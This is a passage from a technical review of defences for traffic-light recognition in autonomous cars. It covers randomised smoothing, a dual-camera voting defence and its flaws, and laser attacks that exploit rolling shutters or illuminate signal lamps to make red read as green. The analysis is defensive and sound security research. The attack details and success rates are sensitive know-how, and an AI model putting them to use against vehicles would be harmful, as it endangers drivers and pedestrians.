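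A lower limit requires a proof that covers every possible change up to some distance. The method here uses a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the network's confidence can change as the image changes. Suppose a network gives red a confidence of 0.80 and green 0.15, and neither can change by more than 5 per unit of distance. The gap of 0.65 can then shrink by at most 10 per unit, so no change smaller than 0.065 can make green overtake red.

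To prove safety over a larger distance, the program can check a fine grid of altered images and use the same argument to cover the gaps between them. In principle, this makes the game search a complete test. But even if each of the 37,632 values could only stay the same, rise one step or fall one step, the number of images to check would have about 18,000 digits.

The group's follow-up, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), computes upper and lower limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The tree search lowers the upper limit while a second, exhaustive search raises the lower one. For one handwritten digit, Wu and colleagues proved that no adversarial example exists within a distance of 0.012, and found one at 2.84, over 200 times as far away. The proven distance equals a change of about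 3 steps out of 255 in one colour value. They also give limits for individual images from CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign collection.

For the Nexar network, however, Wu, Wicker and colleagues repeat the earlier search results and report no lower limit, so neither paper shows that any Nexar image is safe against even a very small change.

Other exact methods are also limited by network size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that they could then handle networks with up to about 100,000 internal signals. Burg's network is tiny, but its first layer alone produces about 200,000.

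### How randomised smoothing works

In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation σ in every colour value. The method doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. The designer normally trains the network on noisy images as well, because a network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones poorly.

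Many random defences have failed once attackers averaged over the randomness. Smoothing differs because it comes with a theorem that holds for every attack within a certain distance, however much the attacker knows. Suppose the network classifies a proportion p of the noisy copies as red. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues proved that the share of red votes after the change is at least

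Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Red is certain to keep its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. The table gives the guaranteed share of red votes for changes of different sizes.

| Size of change | Guaranteed share of red votes |
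|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

Switching one colour channel of one pixel from off to fully on is a change of size 1, so the certificate does not cover it. It also does not cover turning a pixel white or black, which can be a change of up to 1.73. The classifier may still resist these attacks, but there is no proof that it will.

The certificate also falls short of the usual budget of 8/255 per value. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean size of 0.86 on an 11 by 23 pixel crop and 6.1 on a Nexar image. A change with a Euclidean size of 0.32, spread evenly over a Nexar image, alters each value by less than 0.5/255.

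### Why the radius is hard to enlarge

The system can't measure p exactly, so it estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies are classified as red, the radius at σ = 0.25 is only 0.95. Certifying a change of 1 would take about 218,000 copies, all classified as red, and a change of 1.73 would take about three trillion.

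Adding more noise is an easier way to enlarge the radius. At p = 0.9, raising σ to 1 increases the radius to 1.28. But the network then has to classify much noisier images, and its accuracy falls. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet using certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
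|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A classifier with only three classes might do better than one with ImageNet's thousand, but the size of the lamp limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose a lamp covers 4 pixels, and switching it from red to green lowers four red values by 0.8 and raises four green values by 0.8. The two images are then 2.26 apart. Their certified regions can't overlap, because the classifier would have to give two answers for any image in both, so at least one radius must be 1.13 or less. No defence could therefore guarantee both answers against changes of 1.73. In a close crop, where each lamp is 7 pixels across and covers about 38 pixels, the same calculation allows a radius of about 3.5 for both images. Certification therefore looks more promising for a classifier given cropped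 lights than for one given a whole shrunken scene.

Computing time matters less for a small network. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, but a prediction without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, the system gave no prediction for 12% of images. An attacker can also prevent a prediction with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius, by making the vote among the noisy copies nearly even.

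### Certified defences on the road

No published work up to late 2026 appears to have applied a certified defence to traffic lights. The closest uses of smoothing are on signs and street scenes. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) identifies a German sign's shape, then uses a smoothed classifier to choose among signs of that shape. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies networks that label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car and so on, but the labels don't include a traffic light's colour. Ordinary smoothing certified the correct label for 86% of pixels at a radius of 0.41, but only 36% at 0.82.

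A different kind of certificate covers patches, which can change a few pixels by any amount. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied an existing method, PatchCleanser, to German traffic signs. It uses a grid of 36 overlapping square masks, sized so that at least one completely covers any patch of the stated size. The classifier must give the right answer under each mask and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If it does, no patch of that size can change the system's output.

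With ordinary training, the method certified at most 4.8% of the test images, largely because a mask over the centre of a sign hides its symbol. Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on masked images and raised this to 60.0% for patches covering 2.4% of the image.

Traffic lights would probably be harder. In a 32 by 32 pixel image filled from top to bottom by a signal, each lamp is about 10 pixels across, and the masks are 9 by 9. Two masks could hide most of the lit red lamp and most of the dark green one, leaving little to show which was lit. Smaller masks would help, but the grid would need more of them, and masks no larger than the 5 by 5 patch would require 784 positions and over 300,000 pairs per image.

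### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be the wrong one. A classifier that always answered "green" would receive a certificate for every image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that an image someone has already attacked can also receive a certificate. On the road, the system has only the image that reaches it. If an attacker has changed an image of a red light by 1.73 and the smoothed classifier now reads it as green, the system may certify "green" with a radius of 0.32. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. *MRCert* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a masking defence meant to guarantee recovery of the right answer for images that already contain a patch.

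Most physical attacks exceed the distance limit. A 5 by 5 patch can produce a Euclidean change of up to 8.7, and a laser that raises one colour channel by 0.3 over 1,000 pixels produces a change of 9.5. Researchers have tried laser attacks on a model trained on Nexar images. Shifting or rotating the image slightly can also produce a large Euclidean change. A patch certificate covers larger changes, but only inside one small square, so it doesn't cover laser light spread across the frame.

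Robustness proofs can use other measures of image change. *DeepCert* (2021) tested six speed sign classifiers against haze and altered contrast, and found that one that handled haze fairly well did poorly with altered contrast. A similar test for traffic lights could cover glare and overexposure, which often occur on the road without an attacker.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that distance-based certificates are a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses and a way out of the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. This is a reasonable argument for certifying a traffic light classifier, but the proof would cover only the classifier. An attacker could still make the detector miss the light or pass the wrong part of the image to the classifier.

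## A combined defence with preprocessing, two cameras and voting over frames

The defences described so far process one image at a time, but a car films the same traffic light in dozens of frames, often with more than one camera. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) tried to use these extra images in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (FoV means field of view). Their system filters each frame, softens the network's scores, picks the camera with the higher-confidence prediction and takes a vote over several frames.

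They report that the system cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. The rate was 26.4% under attacks aimed at the defence, and a better attack would probably raise it further. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) published a revised version in the journal *Sensors* in March, with more detail on the attacks and an important correction to one layer.

### The videos and the detector

The team took 210 driving sequences from aiMotive, 80 from Waymo and 45 from Udacity, all public datasets, and recorded another 165 in Texas, for a total of 500. The preprint describes 15-second clips and the journal version 1-second clips of 30 frames. The shorter length fits the stated total of 150,000 frames (500 clips × 30 frames × 2 cameras × 5 altered versions). The team used 300 sequences for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test.

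The mid-range camera has a 50-degree view and covers distances up to 50 metres. The long-range camera has a 25-degree view and covers 10 to 200 metres. Udacity's car had only one camera, so for its 45 sequences the team cropped both views from the same image. A single change to that image can therefore affect both views.

The undefended baseline is YOLOv8m, a medium-sized YOLO model with 25.9 million parameters. It finds and classifies traffic lights and signs in one step.

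### From two frames to one answer

At each moment the system receives one frame from each camera. It reduces the mid-range frame to 5 bits per colour value, which leaves 32 levels instead of 256. It runs a median filter over the long-range frame, replacing each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it. A separate procedure in the journal version applies both operations to the same image, so it is unclear which arrangement produced the results.

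The detector then scores the possible classes for each object, and the system converts the scores into probabilities at a temperature of 3, using the formula given earlier for distillation. Next it computes the entropy of each camera's probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The system uses whichever camera's prediction has the lower entropy.

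Finally, it combines the answers from 5 or 7 frames. Each frame votes for a class with the weight

ω = contrast × sharpness × (1 − occlusion)

and the class with the largest total wins. An object must also keep a confidence above 0.6 for three frames in a row before the system tracks it.

### The reported gains

Joshi and colleagues added the layers one at a time and measured the result after each.

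| System | Mean average precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m alone | 70.2 | 37.4% |
| + filtering | 71.8 | 34.2% |
| + "defensive distillation" | 73.5 | 30.8% |
| + choice of camera by entropy | 75.2 | 27.3% |
| + cross-camera validation | 76.9 | 23.6% |
| + voting over frames | 79.8 | 18.2% |

Voting helped most. The published algorithm has no separate step that corresponds to cross-camera validation, so the source of that gain is unclear.

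The journal version defines the attack success rate as the share of all labelled objects that the detector misses, boxes inaccurately or misclassifies. The rate therefore includes objects that the detector would have got wrong without any attack.

For traffic lights, the team reports the average precision for each colour, which depends on how many lights the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

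| Light | Undisturbed | Disturbed, no defence | Disturbed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 91.2 | 73.6 | 85.4 |
| Yellow | 88.4 | 68.9 | 82.3 |
| Green | 90.8 | 71.2 | 84.7 |

The defence recovered about two thirds of the lost precision for each colour. These figures don't show which wrong colour the detector reported.

Training a detector on images with rain, glare and similar disturbances achieved about two thirds of the full defence's improvement. The attack success rate was 28.5%, compared with 41.2% for a detector trained on clean images. This is a fall of 12.7 percentage points, against 19.2 for the full defence. The training needs no second camera and adds no delay.

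### How much survives an attack on the defence

The preprint reports the 26.4% figure in its limitations section and conclusion, without describing the attack, its perturbation budget or the number of steps. That figure reduces the defence's gain relative to the undefended 37.4% from 19.2 points to 11.0, or by about 43%.

The journal version adds a comparison that is kinder to the defence:

| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
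|---|---|---|
| Standard projected gradient descent | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Projected gradient descent aimed at the defence | 42.1% | 26.4% |
| One universal pattern, optimised over seven frames | 39.8% | 23.7% |

Against the strongest attack tried on each system, the gain is 15.7 points. But on a network without a defence, an attack designed around that defence should not normally do more damage than a standard attack. Here it did, which suggests that the standard attack was weak. In the earlier experiment, projected gradient descent cut an undefended sign classifier's accuracy to 8%, while here the undefended detector still handled more than 60% of objects correctly. The journal version gives no perturbation budget for these tests either.

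The adapted attack also seems to have used the wrong method. Joshi and colleagues averaged gradients over the filtering and the temperature, which they call the random parts of the defence. Neither is random, and averaging does not solve the problem of the colour reduction's zero gradient. The identity approximation would, but they do not mention using it. They also do not describe an attack on the choice of camera. The 26.4% is therefore best read as a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

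### Weather counted as an attack

Most of the disturbances in the test imitate rain, fog, glare, dirt, blur and objects blocking the view. The journal version gives separate results for 23 conditions, all of this kind. Such disturbances matter for safety, but they are not designed to mislead the network, so a defence that copes with them may still fail against a deliberate attack.

The journal version is also unclear about which kind of disturbance its headline result describes. Its comparison of attacks lists 18.2% as the success rate of standard projected gradient descent, but its failure analysis divides the same 18.2%, or 548 of 3,012 objects, among bad weather, blocked views, voting delay, glare, unfamiliar signs, small signs and crowded signs. That leaves no failures attributed to the gradient attack, unless the attacked images also contained these problems and the team blamed every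 error on them.

In a small physical check, the team simulated 15 situations with rain, glare, dirt or blocked views, then recreated them with printed signs and photographed each three times. The attack success rate was 31.2% in the simulated images and 28.7% in the photographs. The test included no traffic lights, and a printed sign is a poor substitute for a lamp that emits light.

The reported 95% interval for the photographs, 25.8% to 31.9%, is too narrow for 45 independent trials. With 13 successes in 45 trials, the Wilson interval would be about 18% to 43%. No whole number of successes out of 45 gives 28.7%, so Joshi and colleagues probably counted several objects or frames per photograph. They acknowledge that they would need more than 100 situations for a reliable comparison.

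### Feature squeezing under adaptive attack

Colour reduction and median filtering come from a defence that Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). Reducing the colour levels is meant to remove small changes spread over many pixels, while median filtering is meant to remove large changes to a few pixels. Their system also compared the classifier's probabilities for the original and filtered images, and rejected the image if they differed too much. Joshi and colleagues kept the filters but dropped this comparison.

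The 5-bit setting gives little protection at the usual budget. Its levels are 8 steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so a change of 8 steps moves a colour value by exactly one level, and rounding does not reduce it. Rounding can also enlarge smaller changes, as in the earlier example with eight levels.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of the defence. They included the median filter in the network they attacked. For colour reduction, they attacked the network without the reduction step and checked after each step of the attack whether the colour-reduced image also fooled the classifier, restarting from several random points. They used images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on all the images in every case in the table, so the useful measure is the average Euclidean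 size of the change.

| Defence | Images | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit colour | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| 3 × 3 median filter | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| 1-bit colour, 2 × 2 filter and comparison | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| 3-bit colour | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| 3-bit colour, 2 × 2 filter and comparison | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |

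The two settings that Joshi and colleagues later chose, 5-bit colour and a 3 by 3 filter, made almost no difference on MNIST, though attacks needed larger changes to the image when the colour was much coarser. The comparison step did not catch the attacks on CIFAR-10, where the probabilities differed less for attacked images (0.168 on average) than for the originals (0.225).

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu and colleagues reply to these attacks that a success rate is a poor measure of robustness when the attacker may change any pixel by any amount. This is a fair criticism of the 100% figures, but it doesn't affect the sizes in the table. They also suggest making the filtering random, but an attacker can counter this by averaging over the random choices.

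An attacker may not need to tailor the attack to the defence. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the combined detector on both datasets by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

The published algorithm uses a different filter for each camera. A pattern designed for one filter can fail on another, but an attacker may be able to design one pattern that works on both. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an attack that modelled a smoothing filter as an extra network layer. It defeated the filtered network but failed when the filter was absent. Optimising the pattern on a hybrid network, with and without the filter, produced an attack that worked in both cases.

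The median filter can also erase distant lights. A lamp of 2 by 2 pixels fills at most 4 of the 9 pixels in any 3 by 3 block, so the median is always a background pixel and the lamp disappears. The published algorithm applies this filter to the long-range camera, which the car relies on for the smallest lights.

### A temperature without distillation

In the preprint, Joshi and colleagues call the second layer defensive distillation, but their algorithm only divides the scores by a temperature of 3. They confirm in the journal version that they trained the detector normally and changed the temperature only afterwards. They report a distilled network only as a comparison. Its attack success rate was 29.9%, and the rate with the temperature change alone was 30.8%.

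Dividing every score by the same number cannot change which class comes first. Suppose the scores for a light are 4 for red, 2 for yellow and 1 for green:

| Class | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 84% | 53% |
| Yellow | 11% | 27% |
| Green | 4% | 20% |

If an attack has already made green the top class, green remains the top class after softening. The temperature can still affect the output indirectly, because it changes which objects pass a confidence threshold and can change which camera has the lower entropy. In this example, if the system applies its 0.6 tracking threshold after softening, a correct red reading would fall below it.

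Joshi and colleagues say that the temperature shrinks the gradient available to an attacker by about 40%. But the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent use only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking the gradient doesn't change the step. The procedure is the reverse of distillation, which lowers the temperature after training.

The measured benefit is hard to interpret. The preprint reports a precision of 73.5 and an attack success rate of 30.8% for filtering and "distillation" together. The journal version reports the same figures for the temperature alone, on a detector without filtering. If both are right, filtering adds nothing once the temperature is applied.

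### Choosing the more confident camera

Low entropy means the network is confident, but an attack can make it confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the light is red and the untouched camera's output is 80% red, 15% yellow and 5% green, while an attacker changes the other camera's output to 95% green, 3% yellow and 2% red. The entropies are 0.61 and 0.23, so the system discards the correct answer and reports green.

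Under this rule, an attacker can therefore succeed by fooling one camera, if the network's confidence in the wrong answer is high enough. A safer rule would treat the light as red if either camera reports red. An attacker would then have to fool both, but the car would stop more often at green lights. Choosing by entropy makes more sense against glare or dirt, which tend to blur an image and lower the network's confidence. The preprint calls this layer anomaly detection, but its algorithm always accepts one of the two answers and never raises an alarm.

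The detailed procedure in the journal version introduces another weakness, because it averages the entropy over all the objects in a frame and then keeps only the chosen camera's detections. It could choose a camera with a clear view of several road signs even if the other has a better view of the traffic light. When it chooses the long-range camera, the result omits any light outside that camera's narrower view.

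Joshi and colleagues report that losing one camera reduces the system's mean average precision by 18.3%. That would leave it at about 65, below the undefended detector's 70.2, so an attacker who blinded one camera could make detection less accurate than it would be with no defence. The loss is also much larger than expected from the ablation table, where the two steps that use both cameras add only 3.4 points.

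### When voting helps

A vote corrects errors that appear in a minority of frames. Before voting was added, 23.6% of frames were wrong. If these errors were independent, a simple majority vote over seven frames would be wrong about 6% of the time, but the measured rate was 18.2%. Most of the errors must therefore have lasted through the whole window, so a vote couldn't remove them.

This is to be expected, since the disturbances lasted 2.8 seconds on average. Joshi and colleagues concluded in the preprint that the voting window should be longer than that, but they then used windows of at most 0.23 seconds. In the journal version they defend the short window by saying that the system makes 90 overlapping decisions during a 3-second disturbance, which they call independent. But if glare changes the answer from red to green in every frame, all 90 decisions will be green.

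An attacker may be able to keep a change in place for as long as the light is in view. If seven frames vote with equal weights, fooling the classifier on four of them is enough to decide the vote.

The actual weights may make the attack easier. The journal version replaces the occlusion term with a factor based on the detector's confidence and measures sharpness by the variance of the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours. Faint high-frequency noise increases this variance. If an attacker randomly shifts each pixel of a greyscale frame up or down by 8 steps, the variance rises by about 20 × 8² = 1,280. A frame that started at 300 would then have about five times its original weight and could outvote four clean frames in a window of five. Real attack patterns are less random than this, and a change confined to the light itself would hardly affect the weight of the whole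 frame, but it is still a flaw that adding noise to a frame can increase its weight.

Voting could be made stricter to prevent a car from entering a junction on red. Joshi and colleagues suggest, for future work, that a car should enter only after five consecutive frames agree on the light's state with confidence above 0.9, so that one correctly read red frame would be enough to hold it back. They did not test this rule against attacks.

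Another approach is to train a network to combine the frames. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a network that processes several consecutive frames together and runs at more than 25 frames per second on a small embedded chip. It gave steadier results than single-frame methods in difficult driving conditions. This steadiness is not evidence of resistance to attack, because an attacker with white-box access could compute gradients through all the frames at once.

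### The cost of waiting

A longer window slightly lowers the attack success rate but increases the delay. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) during the window.

| Window | Duration | Attack success rate | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 0.10 s | 21.4% | 1.4 m |
| 5 frames | 0.17 s | 19.1% | 2.3 m |
| 7 frames | 0.23 s | 18.2% | 3.2 m |
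| 15 frames | 0.50 s | 17.8% | 6.9 m |
| 30 frames | 1.00 s | 17.6% | 13.9 m |

Going from 7 frames to 30 lowers the success rate by only 0.6 points but adds more than 10 metres of travel, so 5 to 7 frames is a sensible choice for this test.

The 3.2 metres is close to a worst case for seven frames. If the window contains only past frames and they have equal weight, a new colour wins the vote after four frames, or 1.9 metres. But the voting procedure in the journal version, contrary to its label, also uses frames recorded after the current one. A car would have to wait for those frames.

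Braking from 50 km/h at 5 metres per second squared takes about 19 metres, so an extra 3.2 metres is noticeable but manageable, especially as a yellow phase normally precedes the red. The delay matters more at higher speeds or when a light comes into view late. Joshi and colleagues attribute 12.0% of highway errors to the delay in one part of their paper and 24.1% in another.

### Weighting errors by severity

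Joshi and colleagues also tried to score dangerous errors more heavily than harmless ones, which few other studies of these defences do. Their formula is

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ × confusionᵢⱼ

where confusionᵢⱼ is how often the system reports class i as class j, and wᵢⱼ is the severity of that error. They based the weights on the US manual for traffic signs and signals, and give reading "stop" as "go" ten times the weight of a small error in a speed limit.

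Weighting the errors distinguishes the two classifiers compared earlier, which have the same robust accuracy and made 30 colour errors each. The first read 2 red lights as green and the second read 18. With a weight of 10 for those errors and 1 for the rest, their totals are 48 and 192.

The published scores are harder to use. They rise from 57.1 to 69.3 with the defence, which the team treats as an improvement, but a sum of weighted errors should fall as a system improves. Neither version includes the full set of weights.

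The defence reduced high-risk errors by 32% and the overall attack success rate by 51%, so it was less effective against the errors that matter most. Of the 548 remaining failures, 217 were high-risk, including 76 red lights reported as green.

The journal version doesn't give the number of traffic lights, but the attack success rates imply that there were about 1,500. The attack succeeded on 14.1% of lights and 22.3% of signs, and on 548 of the 3,012 objects overall. The 76 red-to-green errors therefore affected about 5% of all the lights. If half the lights were red, the defended system read about one red light in ten as green.

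### Two versions and the released code

The two versions describe the clips, the second layer, the voting weights and the attack success rate differently, but their main results are identical to the last decimal place. The new descriptions may only clarify what the team originally did. If the team had changed the work itself, at least some of the results should have changed too.

Some figures in the journal version also conflict with each other. A table on colour reduction gives the unfiltered detector a mean average precision of 70.2 on both clean and disturbed images, which would mean the disturbances did no harm. But the separate results for each type of sign and light average 88.1 on clean images and 64.2 on disturbed ones.

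Outside researchers should be able to investigate these points, because the journal version links to a public repository that, according to the team, contains the programs, trained networks and lists of the frames used. The Texas recordings, a third of the sequences, are available only on request. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

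## Lasers, infrared light and changes to the camera

The defences described so far all start from the image that the camera delivers. An attacker can also interfere earlier, by shining light into the lens or onto the signal while the camera takes the picture. Several of the proposed defences against this would change the camera, and researchers have tested few of them.

### A stripe made by the shutter

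Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. A laser pulse shorter than a frame appears only on the rows being exposed at that moment, so the picture shows a coloured stripe across its full width. Yan and colleagues used this effect to lay a green stripe over a red traffic light, or a red stripe over a green one.

The laser can only add light. Suppose a lit red lamp has red, green and blue values of 250, 40 and 30, and the unlit green lamp below it has 20, 20 and 20. A green stripe that adds 10, 150 and 40 turns the red lamp into 255, 190 and 70, which is orange, and the unlit lamp into 30, 170 and 60, which looks like a lit green one. The classifier then receives an image with two bright lamps. The stripe has to cover the whole signal, because a partial stripe breaks up the signal's outline and the detector may miss the light.

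Yan and colleagues tested five cameras with two recognisers, Apollo's and a network built for the Nexar competition. They set up a real signal in 120 arrangements for each colour. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the intended wrong colour.

| Camera | Apollo, red to green | Apollo, green to red | Nexar network, red to green | Nexar network, green to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car camera sensor | 31.7% | 73.3% | 28.3% | 99.2% |
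| Dashcam (Xiaomi) | 32.5% | 17.2% | 14.8% | 64.0% |
| Dashcam (Hikvision) | 15.4% | 39.1% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Phone | 4.4% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
| Small development board | 17.4% | 47.4% | 0% | 100% |

The paper gives overall averages of 20.53% for red to green and 44.95% for green to red. The red-to-green figure matches the table, but the table's green-to-red columns average 53.9%. The most vulnerable camera was the car sensor, which Yan and colleagues believe Tesla has used. It averaged 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red. Some percentages imply fewer than 120 attempts (32.47% fits 25 out of 77), probably because the team left out lights that the recogniser misread without the laser. The averages still give every camera equal weight.

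In a more realistic test, an attacker stood at the roadside and aimed a laser by hand at a moving car. The attack succeeded in 25 of 88 trials, or 28.4%. In this test, the more dangerous change, from red to green, succeeded more often (16 of 38 trials, Wilson interval 28% to 58%) than the change from green to red (9 of 50, 10% to 31%). When the laser was inside the car, so that nobody had to aim from a distance, the attack succeeded in 23 of 27 trials. The difficulty of aiming therefore seems to protect the car more than the recogniser does, and better aiming equipment could remove that protection.

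### Exposing the rows in random order

One of the two shutter changes that Yan and colleagues propose is to expose the rows in a random order, so that a laser pulse hits rows scattered over the whole picture. Suppose the sensor has 960 rows, the signal is 40 rows high and the pulse tints 60 rows. Those 60 rows can cover the entire signal with an ordinary shutter, but only 2.5 of them cross it on average when the order is random.

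The evidence for this defence is a simulated picture before and after the change. Yan and colleagues did not build the shutter. They also did not run either recogniser on a set of such pictures, so they report no success rate.

The order would have to change with every frame, because an attacker with the same camera could work out a single scrambled order built into the chip. Even then, the attacker could use longer pulses. Tinting half the signal's rows would also tint half the rows of everything else, and a recogniser that shrinks the image would blend them into a weaker tint over the whole scene. Yan and colleagues found that wide stripes made a YOLO detector much less confident that it had found a light, so the detector would probably miss the light rather than report a false green. The Nexar network has no separate detector, however, and might still report the wrong colour.

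Exposing the rows in random order could also damage ordinary pictures. A camera whose 1,280 columns span 70 degrees might take 20 milliseconds to expose all its rows. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the scene shifts by about 7 pixels in that time. An ordinary rolling shutter exposes neighbouring rows almost together, so a traffic light only leans slightly. In random order, neighbouring rows would be out of line by 2.4 pixels on average, and a distant light may be only 11 pixels wide. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would reduce accuracy on images that haven't been attacked.

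### Starting each frame at a random row

The other proposal keeps the rows in sequence but starts each frame at a random row. The stripe stays whole but moves to a new place in every frame. An attacker already has little control over where the stripe first lands, because the camera gives no signal when a frame begins. But if they know the frame rate, they can hold the stripe still or let it drift slowly, and a random start would prevent that.

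With the same numbers as before, the stripe covers the whole signal from only 21 of its 960 possible positions, or in 2.2% of frames. That may still be too often, because at 30 frames per second, a three-second attack would cover the signal in at least one frame about 86% of the time. Not every covered frame produces a false green, but a single high-confidence false green is enough to change Apollo's output.

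Yan and colleagues expect the defence to work because scattered errors are unlikely to affect a driving decision. This assumes that the car does not act on a single frame, and a vote over seven frames would meet that condition. If the frames are independent, the stripe would cover the signal in four or more of the seven less than once in 100,000 votes. The attacker would need a stripe 519 rows high, more than half the picture, to cover the signal in half of all frames.

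A random start should also degrade clean images less, because it creates one seam per frame, where the last row exposed meets the first, and that seam would seldom cross a traffic light. It looks like the better of the two designs when combined with voting, although Yan and colleagues did not simulate it.

### Blinding the camera and global shutters

Neither change stops an attacker from leaving the laser on. A strong continuous beam washes out the whole image, and a weaker one tints all of it. Even in the stripe tests, the recogniser often failed to detect the traffic light. The results for individual cameras average about 40% for red lights and 35% for green ones, somewhat higher than the figures in the paper's text.

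Blinding the camera is usually less dangerous than causing a false green, because a car with a map can still slow down. The exception is software that repeats the last colour it detected with certainty when a reading fails. If an attacker blinded the camera during a green phase, such software might keep reporting green after the light had turned red. Limiting this memory to a fraction of a second would reduce the risk.

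A global shutter exposes every row at once, so a pulse affects the whole picture or none of it, and an attacker cannot confine a stripe to the signal. An attacker could still tint the whole image or blind the camera, much as with random row order, but moving objects would not look ragged. Yan and colleagues say rolling shutters dominate because these sensors can be read out only at a limited speed. They did not test a camera with a global shutter.

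Cars already on the road would need a defence in software. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used laser stripes to hide objects from detectors. They then trained a small extra branch on a detector's first layer to recognise the stripes. Versions of this branch classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly and added almost no computing time. The most accurate version raised 9 false alarms, which at 30 frames per second is about one every 13 seconds. Another version raised no false alarms but missed 18 attacked frames.

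The attacked frames were driving videos overlaid with stripes recorded from one camera, so the test does not show how well the detector handles other cameras, or stripes chosen to evade it. Köhler and colleagues also report that stripes are harder to control in dim light, because the camera exposes each row for longer. The exposures overlap, so even a short pulse spreads over much of the image.

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) produced stripes without shining light directly into the lens, by flickering the lamp that lit an object. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a similar attack on signs. Both attacks depend on the order in which the camera captures rows, so a randomised shutter should disrupt them too.

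### Light aimed at the signal itself

Changing the camera's shutter does not help if an attack changes how the signal itself looks. Older traffic lights have a bulb behind each coloured lens and a mirror behind the bulb. In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024), Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser through the lens of an unlit lamp. The mirror scattered the light, and the lamp appeared to be on.

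They tested three classifiers indoors on a real signal. With the red lamp lit, Apollo's classifier classified the light as green under both visible and infrared lasers. A network trained on the LISA collection of American traffic lights did so only under infrared. Autoware's classifier still output some form of red, though sometimes it changed to "red, right turn". These results come from the paper's tables, but according to its description of a test of different beam widths, a visible green laser made all three classifiers misclassify red as green.

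In another indoor test, the camera moved towards the signal at less than walking pace. The LISA network misclassified red as green in 86% of frames and green as red in all of them. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the study covers only colour classification, not detection. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test newer LED signals or run tests outdoors, where they expect an attacker to need a stronger laser.

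The lamp looks lit for the whole frame, so changing the order in which the camera exposes its rows would not keep it out of the image, and neither would a global shutter. Voting across frames would add little, because the attacker can keep the laser on the signal through every frame.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest two checks but tested neither. A car could raise an alarm when two lamps are lit at once, or look for the unusual texture of an infrared laser spot. The first check would cause false alarms in countries such as Germany and Britain, where red and yellow appear together before green. A narrower rule would treat a signal as red whenever its red lamp is lit, since the red bulb stays on during the attack and is usually still visible in the image. This rule would need exceptions for green arrows, and it could not help during a power cut, when a laser can make a dark signal look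 green.

### Infrared light and filters

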